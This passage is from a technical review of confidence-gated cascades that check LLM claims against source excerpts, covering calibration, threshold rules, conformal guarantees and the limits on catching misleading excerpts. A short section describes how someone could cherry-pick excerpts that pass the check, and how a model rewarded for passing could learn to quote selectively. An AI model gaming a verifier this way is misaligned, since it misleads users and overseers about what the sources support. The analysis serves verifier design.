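| Choosing the correct answer to hard questions (JudgeBench) | 78.6% | 0.73 |
| Judging free prose without any evidence (HaluEval) | 53.5% | 0.50 |

Across the RewardBench, JudgeBench and evidence-based HaluEval items, JEV was right on 55.1% of items when its confidence was below 0.6 and 97.8% when its confidence was 1. It was about as accurate as GPT-6 Astra when its confidence was 0.9 or above (94.7% against 94.4%), but less accurate when its confidence was below 0.9 (67.7% against 75.0%). Escalating only the items below 0.9 would therefore have sent GPT-6 Astra the group on which it was more accurate.

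On free prose without evidence, JEV's accuracy was close to chance, but its average confidence was still 0.91. Elaborate wrong answers also misled it. When its confidence was 0.9 or above, its error rate was 1.5% if the better answer was more elaborate and 7.9% if the worse answer was. Li and colleagues conclude that confidence works as a gate where the first model is competent but uncertain, but works poorly where something misleads the model.

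They also found that JEV nearly matched GPT-6 Astra when the verdict could be read directly from the text, but fell behind when it had to be derived, as in mathematics and logic. Checking a claim against an excerpt mostly requires reading, so this result is encouraging for a local check, except when the excerpt is misleading.

HaluEval's evidence task is the closest to a local check. JEV made 171 errors there among 2,491 verdicts with confidence of 0.9 or more, about 45% of all its errors on the task. Many of these may be labeling mistakes in the benchmark. When the researchers reviewed disputed labels in a subset of 240 answers, only 10 of JEV's 30 apparent errors remained. The paper does not report how many of those 10 had high confidence, so the true rate of confident errors on this task is unclear.

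Where JEV was most confident, its errors overlapped heavily with GPT-6 Astra's. JEV gave 2,332 verdicts with confidence 1, of which about 50 were wrong by the supplied labels. The two models differed in correctness on only two of these items, so escalating the verdicts to GPT-6 Astra would have changed almost nothing. Some of the shared errors are probably faulty labels. Where JEV's confidence was below 0.6, GPT-6 Astra was right on 63 of the 96 items that JEV got wrong. On JudgeBench, the two models shared 15 of JEV's 75 errors.

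A full read need not repeat these shared errors, because it supplies text that the first stage never had.

None of JEV's verdicts changed across 96 repeated requests, so comparing repeated runs could not have revealed its errors. Rewording the instructions changed four of 48 verdicts. Asking for the same verdict in a different output format moved the probabilities by up to 0.055 on average, so Li and colleagues advise setting the threshold for one fixed format.

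With a threshold of 0.9 fixed in advance, the gate escalated 31.5% of 1,610 held-out pairs of responses, and those pairs contained 85% of JEV's errors. The cascade was right on 93.4% of all the pairs, compared with 92.5% for GPT-6 Astra alone, at 41% of the fee. In a later live test on 570 pairs from two new workloads, JEV alone scored 76.1%. The cascade matched GPT-6 Astra's 90.2%, but it had to escalate 74% of the pairs to do so.

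These results come from one version of a commercial model. Its training data are not public, so the researchers could not rule out that it had seen some of the test items. Open models of 26 to 31 billion parameters with the same type of output behaved similarly, with selective AUROC between 0.73 and 0.86, compared with 0.82 for JEV on the same items.

### What recalibration can change

Recalibration adjusts confidence scores to fit a set of labelled examples. Temperature scaling divides the log-odds of each verdict by a constant *T* and converts the result back into a probability:

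*p*′ = σ(log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) / *T*), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

A temperature above 1 moves probabilities towards one half, and one below 1 moves them towards 0 or 1. Isotonic regression is more flexible. It fits a step function that never decreases as the original score rises, with steps that minimise the squared difference between the new scores and the labels.

Neither method helps a gate to find errors that it could not find before. With two possible verdicts, temperature scaling leaves the order of confidence unchanged. Isotonic regression applied to confidence does the same, except that it gives equal scores to all excerpts on one step. If a designer applies it to *p* instead, the order of *p* survives, and a gate with two thresholds could have made the same selection from the original scores. (With three or more labels, temperature scaling can reorder some items.)

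Recalibration changes the meaning of a threshold. Li and colleagues fitted a temperature of 4.45 for JEV on HaluEval, which turns a confidence of 0.99 into 0.74. A threshold of 0.9 on the new scale selects the same verdicts as one of about 0.99994 on the old scale. A designer who recalibrates a check but keeps the old threshold could therefore greatly increase the share of cases sent for a full read.

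The fit may not carry over to new items, either. Li and colleagues fitted a temperature for each task on 32 or 64 judgments and measured the result by log loss, which penalises confident errors heavily (lower is better). On new items from the same tasks, log loss improved from 0.496 to 0.304 on HaluEval but worsened from 0.449 to 0.475 on JudgeBench and from 0.192 to 0.216 on RewardBench.

Recalibrating the parts of a combined score, by contrast, can change how the total ranks claims. Fadeeva and colleagues propose FRANQ, which estimates whether a claim is true by combining its AlignScore with two scores based on token probabilities. Applying isotonic regression to the two token-based scores cut FRANQ's ECE on long answers from 0.44 to 0.02. When the researchers recalibrated AlignScore as well, the AUROC for separating true claims from false ones fell from 0.64 to 0.59. They suggest that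 the recalibration discarded useful differences between claims.

### Excerpt labels and document labels

Calibration and ranking both depend on what counts as a right verdict. AlignScore's ECE of 0.05 was measured against whether the retrieved passages support a claim. On the long-answer data, Fadeeva and colleagues also report an ECE of 0.40 for the same score, apparently measured against whether the claims were true. About 91% of the Llama model's claims were true, but the passages supported only 37% of them, partly because the prompt asked the model to also draw on its own knowledge. Many true claims therefore had low scores. The higher ECE reflects the change in labels, not a decline in AlignScore's ability to compare claims with passages.

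Correcting faulty labels can have a similar effect. On the 240 HaluEval answers that Li and colleagues reviewed, JEV's ECE was 0.070 and GPT-6 Astra's was 0.123. After they corrected 28 labels, JEV's ECE fell to 0.017 and Astra's to 0.010. This reversed the order of the two models, even though the models' verdicts had not changed.

FRANQ's central formula splits the probability that a claim is true according to whether the passages support it, and the same split works for an excerpt and its document. Let *E* mean that the excerpt entails the claim and *D* that the document supports it:

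P(*D*) = P(*E*) × P(*D* given *E*) + P(not *E*) × P(*D* given not *E*)

The local check estimates P(*E*). Misleading excerpts lower P(*D* given *E*), a quantity that the local check does not estimate at all.

Suppose a local check marks 1,000 claims as supported, each with a confidence of 0.95, and 950 of the excerpts do entail their claims. The check is perfectly calibrated against excerpt labels. Now suppose 100 of those 950 excerpts are misleading, so the full documents don't support their claims, and the documents behind the other 50 don't either. Only 850 verdicts are right when measured against document labels. Recalibrating on document labels would correct the confidence to 0.85 for all 1,000 claims alike, so the gate would still have to accept or escalate the whole group.

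Fadeeva and colleagues tested what happens when the evidence itself is wrong. They had GPT-4o rewrite half of the retrieved passages with plausible errors, such as a changed date or place, so that a model could follow its source faithfully and still give a false answer. AlignScore was the worst of the 15 scores compared at picking out false answers, with a PR-AUC of 0.659. The Llama model's own probability for the answer, computed without the passages, reached 0.801. The labels again recorded whether answers were true. A falsified passage differs from an accurate excerpt with its context missing, but in both cases the text that the check reads supports the wrong conclusion.

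Document labels take more work to collect than excerpt labels because someone has to read the documents. The sample also has to include verdicts that the gate would accept. Labelling only escalated excerpts would take less work, but it would miss every confident false acceptance.

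## How should the threshold be set?

The best threshold depends on how much harm a false acceptance does, how many resources a full read uses and how often the full read is right. A designer who can estimate these quantities can calculate the threshold. Otherwise, the designer has to choose a tolerable error rate and find a threshold that meets it on labelled data.

### A rule from costs

The threshold calculation starts from the reject option, which lets a classifier decline to decide when it is too uncertain. *Towards a Cascaded LLM Framework for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making* (Fanconi and van der Schaar, 2025) traces the idea to Chow's 1957 and 1970 work on optical character recognition. In an evidence check, declining means reading the full context, which adds cost and can also produce a wrong answer.

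Suppose the local check marks a claim as supported. Let *p* be the probability that the document supports the claim, *L* the loss from a false acceptance and *c* the cost of a full read. Let *e* be the probability of a false acceptance after the full read. Accepting the claim at once has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*L*, and reading the document first has an expected cost of *c* + *eL*. The full read is worth its cost when

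(1 − *p*) − *e* > *c* / *L*

If a false acceptance costs 100 times as much as a full read and *e* is 0.02, the system should escalate every claim with *p* below 0.97. At a *p* of 0.95, accepting the claim costs an average of 5*c*, while reading the full context costs an average of 3*c*. At 0.98, accepting costs only 2*c*.

| Loss from a false acceptance | Error after a full read | Escalate below |
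|---|---|---|
| 20*c* | 0.02 | 0.93 |
| 100*c* | 0.02 | 0.97 |
| 1,000*c* | 0.02 | 0.979 |
| 100*c* | 0.10 | 0.89 |
| 100*c* | 0 | 0.99 |

The threshold never rises above 1 − *e*, however large the loss, because above that point the local verdict is less likely to be wrong than the verdict after a full read. The last row, where the second stage is perfect, corresponds to Chow's rule.

The compute needed for a full read also varies between documents. If one document takes ten times as much as the others, its *c*/*L* rises from 0.01 to 0.1 and its threshold falls from 0.97 to 0.88.

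The rule assumes that *p* is calibrated on document labels. Suppose every claim in a group has *p* = 0.98, and the excerpts do support 98% of the claims, but the full documents support only 88%. The rule accepts the whole group at an expected cost of 2*c* per claim, but the actual cost is 12*c*, four times the cost of reading. Raising the threshold to 0.99 would prevent this, but it would also escalate every other claim with *p* between 0.97 and 0.99.

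The rule also includes no penalty for false rejections. Rejecting every claim would then be the best strategy, so the rule only works for choosing between accepting a claim and reading the document. A system that can also reject claims without a full read needs a second threshold.

### One threshold or two

Let *M* be the cost of rejecting a claim that the document supports, so that rejecting a claim costs *pM* on average. If *M* is 10*c* and reading costs 3*c*, as in the example above, rejection is the cheapest choice when *p* is below 0.30. The system should accept claims when *p* is above 0.97, reject them when *p* is below 0.30, and read the document for the rest. If *M* is no more than about 3*c*, the system should never read the full document.

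By contrast, a gate with a single confidence threshold of 0.97 treats both verdicts alike, so it escalates every claim with *p* between 0.03 and 0.97. When *p* is 0.10, it spends 3*c* to avoid an expected loss of *c*.

Dropping the lower threshold, as Zhan and colleagues do, can also be wasteful. Suppose that 250 of 1,000 claims have a *p* below 0.30, and the documents support 30 of them. Rejecting all 250 costs 300*c*, or 10*c* for each false rejection. Reading all 250 documents costs 250*c* and adds five false acceptances, the error that the gate is meant to prevent. At 100*c* each, they bring the total to 750*c*. In this example, reading the documents is worthwhile only if a false rejection costs more than 25*c*.

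The balance changes if many excerpts contain too little evidence. In Zhang and colleagues' clinical system, about three quarters of the claims that one model's quotes did not fully support had full support elsewhere in the source. A gate that never rereads confident rejections would discard such claims. Calibrating *p* on document labels would help by moving such a group of claims from the rejection range into the uncertain band.

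### Why the second stage matters

The cost rule uses one value of *e* for every claim. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, derive the best rule without this simplification. For a cascade of two classifiers, it escalates a case when

P(second stage is right) − P(first stage is right) > *c* / *L*

If the second stage is right with probability 1 − *e* on every case, this becomes the cost rule above. A confidence gate estimates only the probability that the first stage is right. Jitkrittum and colleagues prove that the gate matches the best rule at every escalation share if ranking cases by that probability gives the same order as ranking them by the difference between the two stages' probabilities of being right. The two orders are the same when the second stage is equally reliable on every case.

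Full reads are unlikely to be so uniform. Here are two invented claims:

| Source of the excerpt | Local check is right | Full read is right | Gain | *c*/*L* | Worth reading? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-page summary | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.08 | 0.01 | Yes |
| 300-page company filing | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.04 | 0.10 | No |

The best rule escalates only the first claim. A confidence threshold can't do that, because any threshold high enough to escalate a claim at 0.90 also escalates one at 0.70.

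Jitkrittum and colleagues tested image classifiers under three conditions in which a confidence gate does badly. In one, the second model had trained on every dog picture in a large collection but on only a few per cent of the other pictures. When the first model was unsure about a picture of something other than a dog, the gate sent it to the second model, which did worse on such pictures than the first. A full read that handles prose well but misreads tables would cause the same problem.

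Another condition was label noise, which the researchers created by giving random labels to the training images in some categories. Both models were close to guessing on those categories, but the gate still escalated the images because the first model was unsure. Vague claims could have the same effect in an evidence check, since even careful readers of the whole document may disagree about whether it supports them.

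In the last condition, some categories had a tenth as many training images as others, but all were equally common in the test. The larger model did better on the categories that were rare in training, but the first model's confidence did not reflect this.

A small network trained to predict where escalation would help did better than the confidence gate in all three conditions. It used only the first model's output probabilities, so the second model did not have to run on every case. However, one version overfitted its training data and failed to generalise to new images.

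Warren and Dras (2025), in *Bi-directional Model Cascading with Proxy Confidence*, apply a similar idea to language models. Their cascade uses a small Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters and a large one with 70 billion. They run the large model once on training questions and measure how its accuracy varies with its uncertainty. A third model, with 86 million parameters, learns to predict the large model's reliability from the question alone. A final classifier combines this prediction with signals from the small model's internal layers to estimate the chance that the small model is wrong and the large one is right.

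This method needed between 5.8% and 42.5% less total computation to match the accuracy of a simpler gate, which uses the small model's highest output probability, at escalation shares of 20% and 40%. Much of the improvement seems to come from the richer signals inside the small model. On two of the five test sets, those signals alone did slightly better than the full method.

One of the two was BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a supplied passage and is the closest of the five to an evidence check. It also produced the study's largest saving, 42.5%. Even the large model's actual confidence did not improve on the small model's signals there, so this saving is not evidence that estimating the second stage's reliability helps.

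*Is Escalation Worth It?* (Bouchard, 2026) shows mathematically that the accuracy gained by escalating cases based on a confidence score, rather than at random, depends on two AUROC terms. Its experiments suggest that the gain from adding stages depends on how well the score separates the current model's right answers from its wrong ones, compared with how well it does so for later models. A score that is low mainly on cases that every stage gets wrong is of little use. The paper also shows that when the thresholds in a longer cascade are set optimally, the expected accuracy gain per unit of later cost is the same at each one. For a system that first reads the surrounding page and then the whole document, a designer can check whether spending slightly more at one threshold would improve accuracy more than spending the same amount at the other.

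These analyses assume that every stage receives the same input. But a full read adds text that the local check does not receive, and the benefit of escalation depends on that text, so the gate can at best estimate the average benefit over all the documents that such an excerpt might come from.

### Choosing a threshold from data

Many designers can't quantify the harm of a false acceptance. They can instead limit the error rate among accepted claims, for example to 5%, and look for the lowest threshold that meets this limit, since a lower threshold means fewer full reads.

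The simplest method is to set the threshold by hand and accept verdicts with a confidence of at least 0.95. This meets the 5% error target if confidence is well calibrated. A designer with labelled data can instead try many thresholds and take the lowest one with a measured error rate below 5%, but this favours thresholds that did well by luck on those examples.

Cross-fitting gives a fairer estimate of how well a sweep will work. With 500 labelled excerpts, the designer makes five groups of 100, chooses a threshold on four groups and measures its errors on the fifth. The designer repeats this for each group, so that every excerpt is tested with a threshold chosen without it. All excerpts from one document should go in the same group, or the test data will share documents with the data used for tuning. The designer then sets the final threshold with a sweep over all 500 excerpts.

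The pooled result estimates the average performance of the whole procedure, not of that final threshold. If the five thresholds range from 0.85 to 0.98, the choice depends heavily on the sample. Cross-fitting can show that a sweep tends to miss its target, but it does not guarantee a limit on the error rate.

In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) had language models predict which of two summaries people would prefer, and measured how often several methods reached 90% agreement with the human majority. The cascade ran from Mistral-7B through GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and abstained if no model was confident enough. The researchers repeated the experiment on 1,000 random splits of the data, with 500 examples for calibration each time.

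| Method | Summary pairs judged | Runs that met the target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with a hand-set threshold of 0.9 | 89.6% | 42.0% |
| Cascade with hand-set thresholds of 0.9 | 64.6% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4 with a threshold from a sweep | 57.7% | 47.5% |
| Cascade with statistically tested thresholds | 55.7% | 90.8% |

The sweep missed the target about half the time. It picks a threshold at which the measured error only just meets the target, so the true error is about as likely to be above the target as below it. The tested thresholds met the target in nine runs out of ten, the rate the researchers had set, and judged almost as many pairs as the sweep.

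A system can also adjust its thresholds after deployment. Fanconi and van der Schaar do this by minimising a weighted sum of errors, computation and referrals to a human expert. They first calibrate confidence on only 100 examples, then replace each hard threshold with a smooth step so that gradient descent can adjust it as new answers arrive.

This is risky for an evidence check. The system gets the correct answer only when it refers a case to the expert, so the new data never include a confident false acceptance. The formula would not reveal such errors either, because it uses the model's calibrated confidence in place of measured accuracy.

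### Guarantees from a finite sample

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, treat the choice of a threshold as a series of hypothesis tests. For each candidate, the hypothesis is that the true error rate exceeds the target α. The designer uses a threshold only if the labelled data reject that hypothesis. Jung and colleagues apply this approach to cascades of language models. Their guarantee for a single judge is that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration sample,

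P(verdict is right | confidence ≥ λ) ≥ 1 − α

where λ is the chosen threshold. The calibration cases must be independent random draws from the same population as the cases that the system will later judge.

In an evidence check, the labels must come from full documents. Suppose a designer wants at most 5% errors among accepted claims (α = 0.05) and allows a 10% chance that the method fails (δ = 0.10). The sample contains 400 claims that the local check marked as supported. The designer fixes the candidate thresholds in advance and tests them from strictest to loosest. For each threshold, the test calculates the probability of seeing so few errors if the true error rate were exactly 5%.

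| Threshold | Claims accepted | Errors | Measured error rate | Probability of so few errors | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 120 | 1 | 0.8% | 1.6% | Pass |
| 0.97 | 200 | 4 | 2.0% | 2.6% | Pass |
| 0.95 | 260 | 9 | 3.5% | 15.9% | Fail, stop |
| 0.90 | 320 | 13 | 4.1% | Not tested | |

A threshold passes if this probability is at most δ. The designer therefore chooses 0.97. With a sweep, the designer would have chosen 0.90, because the measured error rate at that threshold is below 5%. The guarantee requires 120 extra full reads in this sample.

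Stopping at the first failure lets the designer test each threshold at the full 10% level. The Bonferroni correction instead divides δ by the number of tests, so each of the four thresholds would need a probability of at most 2.5%, and only 0.99 would pass. *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing* (2022) gives a simpler test based on Hoeffding's inequality, but with the same measured error rate of 2%, it would need about 1,280 accepted claims instead of 200.

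Jung and colleagues extend the guarantee to a whole cascade by calibrating each stage on the cases that earlier stages left undecided and dividing δ among the stages. With two stages, each test must meet a 5% level, and a threshold of 0.97 still passes. The full read then needs its own threshold, tested on the other 200 claims, and the system must abstain when the full read's confidence is below that threshold. Jung and colleagues escalated to stronger models, but the proof does not depend on what the later stage reads.

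*Learn then Test* can also test pairs of thresholds against several targets at once. A designer could use this to set both edges of an uncertain band while limiting false acceptances and false rejections.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, offer a different guarantee with a simpler calculation. If the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, the designer takes the lowest threshold at which

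(errors + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ α

where *n* is the size of the calibration sample. Suppose the target is that at most 2% of all claims that the local check marks as supported should be false acceptances at the gate. In the example above, a threshold of 0.97 gives 5/401, or 1.2%, and 0.95 gives 10/401, or 2.5%. The designer again chooses 0.97.

This guarantee holds on average over both the calibration data and the new case, as the textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains. A particular calibration sample can therefore produce a threshold that misses the target. When Angelopoulos and colleagues used the method to limit missed tissue in images of gut polyps, the mean error over 1,000 splits was 0.0987, just under the target of 0.1. The standard deviation was 0.0114, so many splits probably exceeded the target.

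The method also requires that a stricter setting never increases the loss on any case. Without this condition, the true error can exceed the target by almost any amount. A gate with a single confidence threshold can violate the condition, because raising the threshold sends more of the check's rejections to a full read, which may wrongly accept some of them. Raising only the acceptance threshold avoids this. For losses that don't meet the condition, *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) shows that a guarantee is still possible if the chosen threshold is stable enough when the calibration data change slightly.

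Designers also need to check whether a guarantee limits errors as a share of accepted claims or of all claims. At 0.97, the four errors are 2% of the accepted claims but 1% of the whole sample. *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (2026) uses all queries as the denominator, so the errors from each stage can be added. If the gate wrongly accepts 1% of all claims and the full read wrongly accepts another 1.5%, the total is 2.5%. If the system accepted only half of the claims, that total would be a 5% error rate among accepted claims.

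The difference matters for *Conformal Cascade* (2026), which replaces the confidence threshold with a set of possible answers. Each stage builds a set that contains the right answer with probability at least 1 − α, and the system accepts an answer only if the set contains no others. With two possible verdicts, a set containing both is never wrong, so every error comes from the smaller sets. Suppose α is 0.05 and 400 of 1,000 claims produce a single verdict. The guarantee allows 50 errors on average across the 1,000 claims, and all 50 could be among those 400, which would make 12.5% of the accepted verdicts wrong.

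### What a guarantee does not cover

All of these guarantees require calibration data that is representative of the new cases. A threshold chosen on trial reports carries no guarantee for company filings. Angelopoulos and colleagues derive a limit on how much the expected error can rise when the data changes, calculated by adding up the statistical distance between each calibration case and the new case. With 400 calibration cases and a distance of only 0.01 for each, the limit on the error rate is above 4, which is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 1.

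If only the mix of documents changes, a designer can correct for it by giving more weight to calibration cases from the types that have become more common. This cannot help with types of document that are missing from the calibration sample.

Jung and colleagues tested their method under a milder change, calibrating it on chatbot answers from one group of models and applying it to answers from another. It met its targets in at least 90.7% of runs. But the prompts and the human preferences came from the same dataset, so the test is weak evidence about how the method would perform if it were calibrated on one kind of document and used on another.

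Changing how the system selects excerpts can also invalidate a guarantee, even if the documents stay the same. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) states the usual assumption that the prediction model remains fixed after calibration. In an evidence check, the search component and the rules for cutting excerpts must also stay fixed. If a developer shortens excerpts from five sentences to one to save tokens, more of them will omit a restriction such as the age limit in the drug trial. The local check's confidence may not fall, and the old threshold would then accept more false claims. A new search model, prompt or full-read model also requires new calibration data.

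The last gap is that, even when nothing changes, a limit on the average error rate does not limit the error rate within a rare class. If 3% of the claims above the threshold rest on misleading excerpts and the system makes no other errors, it meets a 5% target while wrongly accepting every one of those claims.

A designer can set a separate target for misleading excerpts. Both *Learn then Test* and *Conformal Risk Control* can handle several targets at once, but each target needs enough labelled cases of its own. With the binomial test above, the designer needs at least 45 misleading excerpts to show that the gate wrongly accepts at most 5% of such excerpts, and more than 45 if the gate wrongly accepts any in the sample. If 3% of excerpts are misleading, the designer would have to read about 1,500 documents to find 45. The test may also find no acceptable threshold. If most misleading excerpts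 receive a confidence of 0.99, the gate can meet the target only by escalating nearly everything.

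## Why does the gate miss excerpts that the local check confidently accepts?

Whether an excerpt misleads depends on the rest of its document, which the local check does not read. A gate that uses only the check's confidence therefore has no information about the text that would change the verdict.

### Two documents with the same excerpt

Suppose two trial reports both contain the sentence "The drug cut relapses by 40%." In report A, the next sentence limits the result to patients under 40. In report B, the next sentence says the reduction was the same at every age. Only report B supports the claim that the drug cut relapses by 40% across the trial's patients.

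The local check computes a score *s*(*c*, *x*) from the claim *c* and the excerpt *x*. Both are the same in cases A and B, so the score is too, and any gate that relies on it must accept both excerpts or escalate both. This is true whether the score is a trained classifier's probability, a token probability or a model's stated confidence. A check that samples several answers may score A and B differently by chance, but that difference would not reflect anything in the documents. A larger model, more training data or recalibration would not help.

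However, the gate doesn't have to accept the misleading excerpt. If 80% of the documents that contain this sentence support the claim, a score calibrated on document labels would be 0.80 for both reports. A threshold of 0.9 would then escalate both, which would catch report A but also cause an unnecessary full read of report B.

Most local checks instead estimate entailment, which holds for both reports. A more accurate entailment model would probably be more confident about report A's excerpt. Upgrading the local check could therefore reduce ordinary misreadings but also make the gate accept some misleading excerpts that it now escalates.

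Bronder (2026) constructed a similar situation in *Why Didn't It Check?*. Each task gave a language model a table of five candidates with one decisive value missing, which the model could look up with one call. Every prompt had two hidden versions, and the missing value made the same answer right in one and wrong in the other.

In 64 such cases, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model gave a firm answer without enough evidence 21 times. Eleven of these answers were right by luck and ten were wrong. An automatic rule then fetched the missing value in all 21 cases, and the model corrected the ten wrong answers and kept the other eleven. In a later experiment with 33 unsupported answers, evidence against the answer changed all 33 and a reply of the same length with no information changed none, so the corrections came from the new information rather than the extra turn.

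These tasks were artificial, and a second model, Gemma 4, never made the mistake because it always looked up the value. The tables also marked the missing value as unknown, so the rule could find the gap, but an excerpt has no mark to show that the next sentence was left out.

### The ceiling on recall

Recall on misleading excerpts is the fraction of them that the whole system catches. The local stage can do three things with a misleading excerpt: accept the claim, reject it or escalate it. A rejection catches the excerpt at once, and an escalation catches it if the full read reaches the right verdict. Therefore

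recall = P(local rejection | misleading) + P(escalation | misleading) × recall of the full read

Even a perfect full read, with a recall of 1, can't help with claims that never reach it. Since the three probabilities add up to 1, the highest possible recall is

ceiling = 1 − P(acceptance | misleading)

A misleading excerpt entails the claim by definition, so the rejection term covers only cases where the local check misjudges the entailment. A local check that always judged entailment correctly and confidently would accept every misleading excerpt, and the system's recall would be zero.

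In a hypothetical case, a local check screens 10,000 excerpts, of which 500 are misleading. It accepts 7,300, including 300 misleading ones, and escalates the other 2,700, including 200 misleading ones, to a full read. If the full read catches 90% of the misleading excerpts it receives, it finds 180, so recall is 180 / 500, or 36%. A perfect full read would catch only 20 more and raise recall to 40%, because the other 300 never reach it.

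The local check's confidence could still be well calibrated on the excerpts it accepts, even against document labels. Suppose that it averages 0.96 on these excerpts and that the 300 misleading ones are the only errors. Then 7,000 of the 7,300 verdicts are right, or 95.9%, which closely matches the average confidence. The errors are only 4% of the accepted excerpts but 60% of all the misleading ones.

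The gate does help somewhat in this example, since misleading excerpts make up 7.4% of the escalated group and 4.1% of the accepted group. Choosing 2,700 excerpts at random for a full read would catch about 122 misleading ones, a recall of 24%.

### Moving the threshold

Raising the threshold raises the ceiling by 0.2 percentage points for each misleading excerpt that is escalated instead of accepted. How much extra full-context reading this takes depends on how confident the local check is about the 300 misleading excerpts compared with the others it accepts. The table assumes that the misleading excerpts are spread evenly through the accepted group, so the local check is no less confident about them than about the rest.

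| Part of the accepted group now escalated | Full reads | Misleading excerpts still accepted | Ceiling | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,700 | 300 | 40% | 36% |
| A quarter | 4,525 | 225 | 55% | 49.5% |
| Half | 6,350 | 150 | 70% | 63% |
| All | 10,000 | 0 | 100% | 90% |

The first 2,700 full reads caught one misleading excerpt per 15 documents, but the additional reads catch only one per 27. To reach 80% recall, the system would have to read about 86% of the documents, which would lose most of the saving from skipping full reads.

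The misleading excerpts may not be spread evenly across the accepted group's confidence scores. If their confidence were slightly lower than the rest, raising the threshold slightly would catch many of them. But short, unqualified sentences are easy to interpret, and excerpts are often misleading because they leave out a qualification. The misleading excerpts may therefore be among those with the highest confidence, and raising the threshold would then escalate mostly sound excerpts first.

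### Several excerpts for one claim

If a system accepts a claim as soon as any one of its excerpts passes, an unsupported claim gets several chances. If the local check wrongly accepts each excerpt with probability *f*, and the errors are independent, the probability that at least one of *n* excerpts passes is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

With a false-acceptance rate of 2% per excerpt, the chance of at least one false acceptance in five tries is 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6%. It rises to 18.3% with ten tries and 33.2% with twenty. A designer who measured the local check on single excerpts would expect 2%, but the rate over five tries is almost five times that. The system reads the full context only if none of a claim's excerpts clears the threshold, so one confident error prevents a full read.

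In practice, tries are not independent, because five overlapping excerpts from the same page may all omit the same restriction. If the tries always succeed or fail together, the rate stays at 2%. If their errors never coincide, it rises to 10%. Assuming independence therefore gives a rate close to the worst case for the average claim.

Some unsupported claims can be almost certain to pass even when the average pass rate is moderate. Suppose that 4% of unsupported claims have a 50% chance of passing with each excerpt and the rest have no chance. The average is again 2% per excerpt. After five excerpts, only 3.9% of all unsupported claims are expected to have passed, but each of the vulnerable claims has a 97% chance of passing.

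In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) found both kinds of dependence in tests on mathematics problems. A small Llama model solved the average problem 27% of the time. Ten independent tries at that rate would solve 96% of problems, but ten actual tries solved 61%, because the model almost never solved about a third of the problems.

The judges' errors also overlapped. Eight language models judged 11,015 wrong answers, and a third of these answers were accepted by at least six of the models. A randomly chosen judge accepted a wrong answer about 51% of the time, so if the judges had erred independently, six or more would have accepted only about 15% of the answers. Taking the majority vote of nine calls to randomly chosen judges raised the share of wrong answers accepted from 50.7% to 53.4%.

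On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the same procedure cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter. Repeated checks help when the judges make different mistakes, which is unlikely if they all read the same misleading excerpt.

The way a system finds its excerpts also affects the false-acceptance rate. Search software ranks passages by how closely they match the claim, so it tends to return sentences that sound like the claim, whatever the rest of the document says. Measuring the rate on randomly chosen sentences would therefore probably underestimate it.

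Some systems change the claim instead, rewriting it until the check accepts a version. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, show that repeated attempts can't reduce the verifier's probability of accepting a wrong answer, so its errors cap accuracy however much computation the system uses. Iyengar gives a formula for this cap. If a share *p* of the drafts are right, and the check accepts right drafts with probability *τ* and wrong ones with probability *f*, the share of accepted drafts that are right is

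*τp* / (*τp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

Suppose the document supports one draft in twenty, and the check accepts 90% of supported drafts and 2% of unsupported ones. Then 30% of the accepted drafts are unsupported. Allowing more attempts makes the system more likely to deliver something, but the share of accepted drafts that are unsupported stays the same.

### When the party choosing the excerpt wants the claim accepted

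Misleading excerpts can arise by accident, but they can also be chosen deliberately. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) defines cherry-picking as presenting only the facts, quotes or studies that favour one narrative and omitting readily available evidence against it. According to research summarised in *Latent Causal Void* (2026), misinformation can be made from real news by leaving out details step by step. Every remaining sentence can be accurate, so checking each one for truth would not expose the misinformation.

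The average false-acceptance rate hardly matters to someone who wants a claim accepted, because they need only one sentence that passes. Suppose each sentence in a 1,000-sentence company filing has an independent 0.1% chance of passing as support for a false claim. Someone who can try every sentence then has a 63% chance of finding one that passes. If they can also see the local check's confidence, they can use it to pick an excerpt that the gate won't send for a full read.

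If a developer rewards a language model whenever the local check accepts its claims and quotes, training could favour short quotes that leave out the source's qualifications, even if no one intends it, because these quotes pass more often.

### Errors above the threshold in DeepHalluBench

The DeepHalluBench verifier accepts a claim at once if its entailment model's confidence is above 0.99. The table compares the errors accepted this way with all the errors that remained in Zhan and colleagues' tests.

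| | FEVER | SciFact-Open |
|---|---|---|
| Claims tested | 659 | 279 |
| Accuracy of the whole cascade | 94.02% | 86.23% |
| Errors left, approximately | 39 | 38 |
| Errors accepted above 0.99 | 4 | 11 |
| Share of the errors left | 10% | 29% |
| Accuracy if the judge made no errors | 99.4% | 96.1% |

The last row is the equivalent of the recall ceiling. Even a perfect second stage would have left about 4% of the SciFact-Open verdicts wrong. But the judge caused most of the remaining errors, about 35 on FEVER and 27 on SciFact-Open. In both tests, improving the judge would have helped more than improving the gate.

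These counts include errors of every kind, so the 11 on SciFact-Open are not 11 misleading excerpts.

### A study of the verifier's blind spot

*Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) measures confident false acceptances on mathematics problems with known answers. In the paper's cascade, a small "student" model solves each problem, and a verifier reads the problem and the solution but not the known answer, which is used only to count errors. If the verifier accepts the solution, the system delivers it. Otherwise, a "teacher" model supplies a replacement.

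Their main measure is the blind-spot rate, the share of the student's wrong answers that the verifier accepts. It corresponds to P(acceptance | misleading) in the recall formula, so a blind-spot rate of 0.42 means the cascade can correct at most 58% of the student's errors.

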